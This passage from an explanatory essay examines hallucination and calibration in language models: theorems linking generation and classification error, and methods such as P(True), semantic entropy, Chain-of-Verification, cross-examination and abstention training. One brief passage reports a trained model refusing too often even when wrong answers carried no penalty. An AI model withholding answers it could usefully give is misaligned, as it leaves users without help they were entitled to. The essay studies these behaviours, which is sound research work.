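Suppose a decision model returns 0.97 for the false statement "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June", and the software saves every birthday rated above 0.9. Anyone who looks up the date in the database will be as misinformed as if a chatbot had made it up. The user supplied the date, but the software saved it because the model rated it above 0.9.

A question can also assume something false. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. A more ordinary case is "Did the customer complain before the refund arrived?", asked about a customer who never got a refund. Jev has to return a number. If it returns 0.1, the software may act as if the complaint came after a refund that never happened. A careful developer also asks whether there was a refund, and ignores the answer about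 timing if there probably wasn't. Jev answers the questions in a request independently, so the developer's code has to do this check.

The right answer may be missing from the options. Tom's Hardware describes a shop that asks which remedy a customer prefers, with the options "refund", "store credit" and "unclear". Some customers will want a replacement. Suppose that a model with all four options would give these probabilities, and that removing "replacement" simply rescales the others:

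| Option | With "replacement" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.900 | – |
| Store credit | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| Refund | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Unclear | 0.003 | 0.03 |

"Store credit" now looks as certain as "replacement" did. Adding a "none of these" option helps only if the model chooses it when it is correct. On medical exam questions where "I don't know or cannot answer" was the correct option, Jev chose it only about a tenth of the time.

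Finally, the supplied record may not support the judgement. Suppose a record shows that a parcel left the warehouse on 3 May, and the question is whether the customer received it. Most parcels arrive, so 0.95 may be a well-calibrated answer. But the record does not show that the parcel was delivered, and a shop that needs proof of delivery would be misled by that answer even if the parcel arrived. According to Tom's Hardware, Jev draws on both the supplied state and its own training, so supplying context does not confine the answer to it.

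Kalai and Vempala use the term closed-domain hallucination for facts that a model adds to a source document. They see no clear statistical reason why such errors must happen, because one can check the output against the document. With Jev, the developer can ask "Does the record show that the customer received the parcel?" instead of "Did the customer receive the parcel?" The wording matters because Jev, as Tom's Hardware also warns, may answer a question's literal wording rather than its meaning.

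### How far a visible probability helps

The best defence of Jev is that it returns a probability with every answer. Almeida argues that a model that gets a task right 95% of the time can't automate it unless it flags the other 5%. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) likewise describes confidence as a way to decide when to act and when to defer. If a model has no information about Kalai and returns 0.003 for 15 June, software using it discards the date, whereas a reader who gets only "15 June" from a chatbot has no such warning.

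A threshold removes wrong answers only when they have low probabilities. In Islam's test on bank messages, about 13 of the roughly 505 answers with a confidence of 1.0 were wrong, and no threshold can remove them without also removing the correct ones. In the shop example, the missing option causes the high probability.

Even perfect calibration leaves errors. Suppose software accepts 1,000 statements from a calibrated model, with an average probability of 0.95. The expected number of false statements is the sum of the probabilities that each one is false:

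Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 50

If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually be between about 36 and 64. It can vary much more if many statements depend on the same mistaken belief, for example about one company. The user can use the probabilities to estimate how many statements are wrong, but not to identify which ones.

The user needs an average probability of 0.999 to expect only one false statement in 1,000. Noul appears to round to two decimals, so a result of 1.00 could mean 0.996 (four errors in 1,000) or 0.9999 (one error in 10,000).

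Errors also accumulate when software combines answers, which TypeSafe AI recommends for difficult questions. If a decision depends on ten answers all being correct, each has a 0.95 chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Almeida claims both that Jev can't hallucinate and that it is calibrated. If it is calibrated, about one in twenty of the statements it rates at 0.95 must be false. The claims are consistent only if these confident mistakes don't count as hallucinations.

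### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

There is a more general argument for asking models to judge text instead of writing it. It rests on the inequality by Kalai and colleagues, given at the start in its approximate form. The exact version needs these terms:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p(x) is the probability of text x in the training distribution, which contains only valid texts. p̂(x) is the probability that the model writes x.
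- G is the generation error, the share of the model's texts that are wrong.
- M is the misclassification rate in the yes/no test. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, and half are wrong texts chosen at random, all equally likely. The classifier accepts x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts.

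The theorem is

G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately.

1. Take the wrong texts that the classifier accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to G as to M.
2. Now take the valid texts that the classifier rejects. Let p(B) be the training probability of all rejected texts. Training texts are half of the test, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to M.
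3. The model writes rejected texts with a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Some of them are valid, but there are at most |V| of these, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, is on wrong texts.
4. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people appear equally often in the training distribution, so |V| is 1,000 and |E| is 364 × 1,000 = 364,000. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It writes about all 1,000 people equally often, but picks dates at random for the 200 whose birthdays it hasn't learned.

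Each statement about those 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects all of them, including the 200 right ones, which make up 10% of the test. It makes no other mistakes, so M is 0.10. The accepted texts are the 800 learned birthdays, which have a total probability of 0.8 both in the model and in training, so δ is 0. The theorem gives

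G ≥ 0.20 − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197

The actual generation error is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199, so the bound is very close here.

The same model could avoid all errors by writing only about the 800 people it knows. M would still be 0.10, but δ would rise to 0.2, and the lower bound would fall just below zero. So a model can be free of errors, but in cases like this it has to depart from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their counterexample is a system that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

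Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted texts by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the pretraining loss initially changes at a rate of δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss, so training that can make this adjustment will reduce δ.

For yes/no questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound becomes useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with exactly one right answer among C options:

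G ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × M*

Here M* is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type can reach at any threshold. With two options, G is at least M*, and this bound has no calibration term.

Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". In both cases its prediction depends only on "out of", so if the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Restricting it to two well-formed answers doesn't help, because it lacks the information needed to choose.

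### Why a good judge can be a poor source

The theorem implies that when the two correction terms are small, a model that writes few errors must also do well in the yes/no test. But a model that does well in the test may still write many errors.

A variation on the birthday example shows this. Suppose a model writes each of the 1,000 right statements with probability 0.0007 and one false statement with probability 0.3. Used as a classifier, it makes one mistake among 365,000 statements, and that statement hardly ever comes up in the test. δ is 0 because the accepted texts have a total probability of 1 both in the model and in training, yet 30% of what the model writes is false.

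A separate judge has a different problem when someone uses it to find an answer. Suppose it accepts 99% of right birthdays and 1% of wrong ones, so it is 99% accurate on a balanced test. If we ask it about all 365 dates for one person, it will accept on average

0.99 + 364 × 0.01 = 4.63 dates

At most one of the dates is right. The judge can still identify the birthday if it gives that date a higher probability than all the others, but accuracy on a balanced test doesn't guarantee this.

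There is no complete list of possible titles for Kalai's dissertation, so somebody has to propose them, and a judge can't accept the right one if nobody proposes it. Proposed titles are also likely to be harder to judge than the random errors in the theorem's test, because whoever proposes them finds them plausible.

### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is about models that generate text, and it uses a different meaning of calibration. Its title therefore does not imply that a calibrated Jev has to hallucinate too.

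Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes without a prompt. Each of its training documents contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The facts are arbitrary, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday and where, so nobody can use the facts in the documents to infer those left out.

The main quantity is the **monofact rate**, the number of facts that appear exactly once in training divided by the number of documents. It estimates how often a further document would contain a new fact. Suppose ten documents contain the facts A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F. Three facts appear once, so we expect roughly 30% of further documents to contain a new fact.

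A model that imitates this source closely will also write something new about 30% of the time. It has no way of knowing which unseen statements are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of its new statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. They then prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

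hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Take a million documents, a monofact rate of 0.20, miscalibration of 0.05, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The hallucination rate is then at least 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.143.

Calibration here concerns how often the model writes a statement. Among statements that the model writes with probability z, the average frequency in natural text must also be z. Elsewhere in this discussion, calibration means that among statements rated z, a share z is true. The same statement can have very different probabilities in the two senses. "Paris is the capital of France" is almost certainly true, but the chance that it is the next statement someone writes may be less than one in a million.

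The lower bound therefore does not apply to calibrated yes/no answers. A decision model with no information about Kalai's birthday can return 1/365 for every date. These answers are calibrated and make no false claim. A text generator that also lacks this information and is trained to imitate its source will produce wrong dates.

Confusing the two meanings also makes some of the evidence look stronger than it is. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the trade-off with GPT-4, which became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. They note that those measurements come from a multiple-choice test, not from the frequencies of generated statements. The measurements therefore don't show that GPT-4 lost calibration in the sense the theorem requires.

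Kalai and Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Further training can reduce it, but makes the model less calibrated in their sense. Their result gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear several times in training, or about facts that follow a rule, as in arithmetic. Titles of books and articles usually appear more than once, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala mention limited model capacity as one possible cause.

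The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this result to questions with prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". In place of the monofact rate, it uses the share of training examples whose question is answered only once. With N training examples and at least K wrong answers to each question, the new bound is

G ≥ share answered once − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise their bound by saying that if 20% of birthdays appear once in training, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds only approximately, and only for large training sets. With K = 364 and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 18% for 100 million examples, about 8% for a million, and below zero for 10,000.

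### Objections to the theorems

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training data can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain then counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

They also show that a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions becomes useless for large training sets. If there are 10,000 unseen statements for every fact, this happens at about 10,000 documents. The version above avoids the problem by assuming that unseen statements have the same expected frequency. The weaker version leaves open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination, but Das and Srivastava prove from the same weaker assumptions that it cannot for any model that writes statements absent from its training data.

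Their result doesn't require calibration. If there are at most F facts and u unseen statements, all equally likely to be true, each has at most an F/u chance of being true. A model that writes any of them will almost certainly produce some falsehoods. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops writing statements that aren't in its training data. A decision model trivially meets this condition because it writes no statements.

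The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails whenever a model can work out from its training data whether one of them is true. If the data gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, "The bridge opened before 1940" is much more likely to be true than a random unseen statement. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases by considering only arbitrary facts, so neither result shows that drawing conclusions from known facts leads to hallucination.

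Das and Srivastava tested their idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The hallucination rate closely followed the share of generated texts that were new. However, the judges, both people and language models, decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about factual errors in modern language models.

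Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's bound empirically. They considered treating it as an equation to estimate how much each percentage point of monofacts or miscalibration adds to hallucination, but the coefficients varied so much with the model and the data that they kept only the general relationship. They also note that miscalibration in this sense depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown. We therefore can't simply calculate a commercial model's hallucination rate from the formula.

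Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits in their 2025 paper's framework. It counts a biography with one false detail as an error, the same as one with twenty. It also counts an answer about mobile phones as valid even if the user meant landlines, unless the prompt makes that meaning clear.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* that every model without outside help must hallucinate, not only base models. One of their proofs uses the yes/no question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose a model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.5 for all but a finite number of programs. Someone could store the exceptions in a table and use the model for everything else. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

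This proof also applies to a decision model. But Shi and colleagues measure hallucination by −ln P(correct answer) and count any value above a limit smaller than ln 2. A model that returns 0.5 because it can't tell whether the program will stop scores ln 2, so it counts as hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues, in contrast, don't count "I don't know" as an error. Shi and colleagues' proof shows that no model can answer all such questions correctly, but it gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about refunds, parcels or birthdays.

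## Using yes/no probabilities to check or withhold free-form answers

A decision model can't write a biography, a summary or an explanation, but its yes/no probabilities can help check one. Software can use the model to estimate how likely each statement in a finished text is to be true, then change or remove the doubtful ones. Falsehoods may become rarer because the answers improve, or just because they contain fewer claims. Evaluations need to count these effects separately, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" also makes no false claims.

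### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. A language model writes an answer in the ordinary way.
2. A model splits the answer into separate claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "She was born there" becomes "Hillary Clinton was born in Chicago".
3. The software asks for the probability that each claim is true, for example with P(True).
4. The software keeps the claims with high probabilities, and hedges, revises or drops the others.

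Hedging keeps the claim and adds a "possibly" or a percentage. A false claim stays false, but the text no longer presents it as fact. Revising replaces the claim with a more probable one, and dropping it shortens the answer. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that scores claims with more than 30 methods. Most of these methods take a question and an answer as input, so the library can first write a question that fits each claim.

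Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a calibrated probability of 0.95. Such answers contain an average of 0.5 false claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.60. Each claim would need a probability of about 0.995 for the whole answer to reach 0.95. The same calculation applies when software combines ten independent answers, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct.

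Dropping claims from an answer helps when their probabilities differ. If nine claims each have a probability of 0.98 and the tenth has 0.60, the probability that the whole answer is true is 0.50. Dropping the tenth claim raises it to 0.83. If all ten claims have a probability of 0.95, a threshold either keeps the whole answer or deletes it.

Claims in the same answer are rarely independent. For example, a model that has confused two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once. If each of ten claims has a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true lies between 0.50, if no two errors ever occur together, and 0.95, if all ten errors always do.

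Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with math solutions, where a wrong solution often contains several errors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to state a confidence for each step, but they only had labels for the final answers, so they had to combine the confidences into one number. Multiplying them let the model stay overconfident about individual steps. Ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, but 0.8 may be far too high for each step. Using the lowest confidence instead forced the model to find the weak step. On hard competition problems, the AUROC for individual steps was 0.79 with the lowest confidence and 0.74 with the product.

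### When to withhold an answer

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold t. With t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, with 0.75 it costs 3, and with 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper by Kalai and colleagues gives 2 for 0.75, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

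Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state this rule in the instructions of benchmarks already in use. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", a model with no information about Kalai's birthday can guess without lowering its score. Under the rule with t = 0.5, the same guess would lower its score by 0.995 points on average.

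Withholding answers also withholds some correct ones. For example, a calibrated model might answer 100 questions and give 40 of its answers a 0.95 probability of being correct, 30 a probability of 0.70, and 30 a probability of 0.20.

| Model answers if the probability is above | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy of given answers | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
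| 0 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 30 | −250 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 84% | 48 | −40 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% | 36 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents nine errors and loses 21 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is. The accuracy in the fifth column goes up, but the number of right answers only goes down, because a threshold withholds answers without correcting any. In Madrid-García's medical exam test, for example, Jev would have left about half of the questions unanswered at a threshold of 0.9.

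Whether the model should withhold a longer answer depends on what counts as an error. With t = 0.9, each of the ten claims passes on its own at 0.95. But if a single false claim makes the whole answer wrong, as in the framework of Kalai and colleagues, the answer has only a 0.60 probability of being correct, and the model should withhold it.

### P(True) against semantic entropy

A threshold works well only if the probabilities separate true answers from false ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared P(True) with a method that puts the same question to a model several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies, without asking the model to judge anything.

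For each question, they sampled ten answers and had a language model sort them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. **Semantic entropy** measures how spread out the groups are:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of the meaning c. When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers with that meaning works about as well. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If seven share one meaning and three share another, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is picking answers arbitrarily. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

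The main experiment tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), even though the P(True) prompts included the other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. Entropy over exact wordings had an AUROC of 0.691, so most of the advantage comes from grouping answers by meaning.

This method flags questions the model should not answer, so any drop in falsehoods comes from giving fewer answers. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. It can also flag correct answers, as it did when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, because it treated the two dates as different meanings.

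Farquhar and colleagues also checked 150 individual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They wrote questions that each claim would answer and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than P(True). But when they used each method to remove the 20% of claims it rated most suspicious, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). With only 150 claims, that difference may be due to chance.

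They noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and expected it to become more competitive. A later comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues partly supports this. The table gives AUROC figures for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | Trivia questions | Math word problems | Claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
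| Stated confidence | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

Of the three methods, P(True) did best on math and stated confidence did worst, while the order was reversed on trivia. But with Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy beat P(True) on math too, 0.699 to 0.654. No single method can be recommended for everything, so developers need to compare them on their own kind of question.

All three methods did poorly on biographies, the test closest to what chatbot users want checked. This may be partly because an automated procedure based on Google searches decided which claims were true, and its mistakes would lower every method's AUROC. Even so, the results on trivia questions probably overstate how reliable claim-by-claim checking is.

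### Checking with further questions

In **Chain-of-Verification**, a model drafts an answer, lists questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions, and writes a corrected version. In an example from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), the model was asked for politicians born in New York, and its draft included Hillary Clinton. When asked where Clinton was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

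They tested the method with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, without giving it access to any outside source. These are the results of the best version for each task:

| Task | Measure | Draft only | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | True names per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| | False names per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Biographies | Facts per biography | 16.6 | 12.3 |
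| | Share of facts with support | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Questions with several short answers | Share of given answers that are right | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| | Share of right answers that are given | 0.38 | 0.46 |

In the lists, the model dropped about three quarters of the false names, but also about a third of the true ones. The biographies improved in much the same way. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts before the check, and 8.8 and 3.5 after it, so the check removed about half of the unsupported facts and added no supported ones overall.

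The model did improve on the questions with several short answers. It found correct answers that were missing from its drafts, as the last row shows, so the drop in falsehoods was not only due to the model saying less.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared open questions, such as "Where was Clinton born?", with yes/no questions that contain the claim. They used 55 requests for lists, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam. After a check with open questions, 22% of the listed items were right, compared with 19% after yes/no questions. They attributed the difference to models' tendency to agree with the claim in the question, which they saw in some examples with ChatGPT.

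This is a small difference on a small test, and the model replied in words rather than giving a probability. With probabilities, a developer could correct a constant lean towards "yes" by raising the threshold for counting an answer as "yes". The experiment is a good reason not to take a written "yes" at face value, but it doesn't show that yes/no probabilities are worse than open questions.

Whether the model's draft was in the prompt mattered more than the type of question. When the draft was included, only 15% of the items were right with either type, because the model tended to repeat the draft. A claim should therefore be checked in a new prompt that leaves out the text it came from.

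Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, extended the questioning to a cross-examination. An examiner model questions the model that made a claim, asks follow-up questions based on its answers, and then decides whether the claim is correct. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the same model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. In two of the three experiments, the same model served as both examiner and examined model, with different instructions for each role.

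When GPT-3 examined its own claims on four datasets, the simple question "Are you sure?" caught between 18% and 23% of the false ones. Three cross-examinations with a majority vote caught between 71% and 78%. From the published rates, we can work out what would happen to 1,000 of GPT-3's answers to trivia questions if software deleted every rejected claim:

| Check | False claims deleted | True claims deleted | False claims left | Accuracy of what is left |
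|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 258 | 74% |
| "Are you sure?" | 51 | 13 | 207 | 78% |
| Cross-examination | 186 | 38 | 72 | 91% |

Cross-examination would remove almost three quarters of the falsehoods and about 5% of the true claims. The improvement comes entirely from deleting claims, since the method doesn't propose better ones. It also takes a lot of computation, with six or seven questions per examination and three examinations per claim. For GPT-4o-mini, Yaldiz and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.718 for cross-examination on trivia and 0.768 on math, both lower than for P(True). The large gain over "Are you sure?" in 2023 may therefore be due as much to the weakness of that question as to the strength of cross-examination.

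### Training a model to decline

These methods all check a model from the outside, but developers can also train the model to abstain at a threshold t that the user chooses. Kalai and colleagues call this **behavioural calibration**. Wu and colleagues first tried putting a randomly chosen t and the penalty for errors into each training prompt, but the model's refusals hardly depended on t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

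They then had the model always give an answer and a confidence q, and software withheld the answer if q was below t. For a fixed t, the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. An answer that is right with probability p has an average reward of 2p − 1, so answering is again better exactly when p is above t.

The researchers didn't pick a particular t but averaged the reward over all values between 0 and 1. The software answers for every t below q and abstains for every t above it. The abstentions contribute

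∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = q − q²

The answers contribute q if they are right and −q if they are wrong, so the total is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This equals c − (q − c)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train for correctness and calibration together. Training a model with that reward in effect trains it for every threshold at once.

The table shows the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems. A problem counts as "handled correctly" if the model gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one.

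| | Reward for correctness only | Reward averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no abstention | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| AUROC of the confidence | 0.786 | 0.902 |
| Handled correctly at a threshold of 0.5 | 38.8% | 78.2% |

The newly trained model gave a wrong answer to at most 21.8% of the problems when it could abstain, but would have gotten 60.5% wrong otherwise. Accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, so nearly all of the reduction in wrong answers came from withheld answers.

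Wu and colleagues had trained the model only on math, but they also tested it on SimpleQA, the collection of questions about obscure facts. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which supports their view that a model can learn to judge its own answers without learning more facts. The actual values of the probabilities transferred poorly. Only 5.8% of the model's answers were right. With a threshold of 0.5, it handled 54% of the questions correctly, either by giving a right answer or by withholding a wrong one. Withheld right answers account for at most 5.8 points of the remaining 46, so it still gave wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. GPT-5 handled 73% correctly, partly because far more of its answers were right.

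### Saying less instead of nothing

A model could answer "sometime in autumn" instead of giving a wrong date or no date. A vaguer claim is at least as likely to be true as a specific claim that implies it. For example, a person is at least as likely to have been born in Ukraine as in Kyiv, because Kyiv is in Ukraine.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme sample 100 answers from Llama 3 8B to a question and group them by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they add similar answers until the set covers a chosen share of the 100. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others. They use questions with known answers to find how large the share must be for the claims to reach a given accuracy.

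One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong. The next version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The claim became true only when it no longer specified a part of Ukraine.

A model can reply to every question and still make fewer false claims if its replies are vaguer. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of true claims far more than abstaining did, and Llama's vague answers were true more often than the specific answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. That comparison favors Llama, because "a city in Ukraine" counts as true even if the user needed the name of the city. Jiang and colleagues found that the claims became steadily less informative as accuracy rose.

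Making an answer less specific until it reaches a high probability is more useful when the model has partial knowledge, such as the decade of an event but not the year. If the model has no information about a birthday, a claim must cover 347 of the 365 days to reach a probability of 0.95, and "I don't know" would be more honest.

Sampling 100 answers to each question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained Llama to rewrite claims in one step. This made claims in biographies more accurate. Without this training, telling Llama to make a claim less specific until it was true did not work reliably.

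### Are models better at judging answers than at writing them?

A self-check is useful only if the model is in some way better at judging answers than at writing them. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, and Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that as models got larger, they improved faster at checking answers than at writing them. The size of the advantage depends on the measure used.

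Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. The gap looks very large, but the tasks are different, and it is easier to say where a given politician was born than to name politicians born in a given city. The percentages are also hard to compare because a judge that rejected every name would have been right 83% of the time.

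It is fairer to compare answering and judging on the same claims. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-3 answered 74% of the trivia questions correctly. We calculate from their figures that it confirmed 94% of its claims when asked "Are you sure?", and that 78% of its verdicts were right. Accepting every claim would have been right 74% of the time, so GPT-3 was barely better at judging its answers than at writing them. After cross-examination, 89% of the verdicts were right, so the model had relevant knowledge that a single question did not bring out.

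The 94% figure measures how often the model's judgments agree with its own generated answers. High agreement doesn't show that the answers are reliable, because GPT-3 also judged about 80% of its false claims to be true. If a model always agreed with its own answers, its judgments couldn't be used to detect errors. Low agreement is more informative, because when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the judgment must be wrong.

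Cohen and colleagues also had the models make up false answers on purpose, then cross-examined those answers in the same way. The table shows how many false claims GPT-3 rejected.

| Dataset | GPT-3's own mistakes | Falsehoods it made up on request |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.1% | 98.5% |
| Natural Questions (searches by Google users) | 76.8% | 92.0% |
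| PopQA (less well-known subjects) | 71.4% | 88.0% |

On three of the four datasets, GPT-3 was much better at rejecting falsehoods it was told to write than at rejecting its real mistakes, probably because it has some information about the right answer when told to avoid it. Tests that use these falsehoods can therefore make a checker look better than it will be on a model's real mistakes.

These experiments, which used models from 2022 and 2023, show that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. The figures may be quite different for a model that reasons at length before it answers, since it may already have done much of the checking.

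### Errors that pass their own check

A self-check works best on arbitrary errors. If a model picks a date almost at random, it will probably give that date a low probability afterwards, or pick a different one when asked again. But if it has learned a wrong date, the same mistaken association produces both the answer and the model's judgment of it. GPT-3 and ChatGPT made errors of this kind under cross-examination. For example, one model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six, and gave the same number when the examiner asked how many corners an octahedron has.

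Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where a false claim passed, the model had also given false answers to the examiner's questions. These answers were consistent with the claim, so the examiner found no contradiction.

We can calculate how much this matters. Let w be the share of claims that are false at the start, a the share of false claims that pass the check, and b the share of true claims that pass. Among the claims that remain, the false share is

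wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

Suppose 20% of the claims are false and the judge accepts 95% of the true ones. If it also accepts 80% of the false ones, as GPT-3 did when asked whether it was sure, 17% of the accepted claims are false, so the check helps very little. If it accepts 20% of the false ones, only 5% of the accepted claims are false.

Recent models still make many confident errors. In the 2026 test with buried evidence, a threshold of 0.9 on stated confidence would have removed only five of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, and nearly a fifth of the remaining answers were wrong. Asking a separate yes/no question might work better than using stated confidence.

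**Retrieval** means finding documents that bear on a claim and giving them to the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends combining it with self-checks, and warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers if it relies only on the model's memory, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. With a document, the model can be asked whether the passage supports the claim instead of whether the claim is true, so its answer need not depend on an error in its memory. In the biography test by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a commercial system that searched the web was more accurate than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts, though less accurate on common ones.

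Retrieval helps only if the system finds the right passage and reads it correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing useful, a model trained to guess will still guess. Documents also don't help with errors such as miscounting letters. In the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues, a check based on Google searches had an AUROC of 0.779 on GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers, about the same as P(True) at 0.772. For Llama-3-8B, the search-based check was worse, at 0.672 against 0.727 for P(True).

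A second model can catch errors that it doesn't share with the first. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Yaldiz and colleagues tested a method in which several language models work together. On GPT-4o-mini's math answers, it had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.833 for P(True). On trivia the two were almost equal, at 0.778 and 0.772. This is probably because another model can redo a calculation but can't supply an obscure fact that it never learned either. Models trained on much the same text will also have learned many of the same misconceptions.

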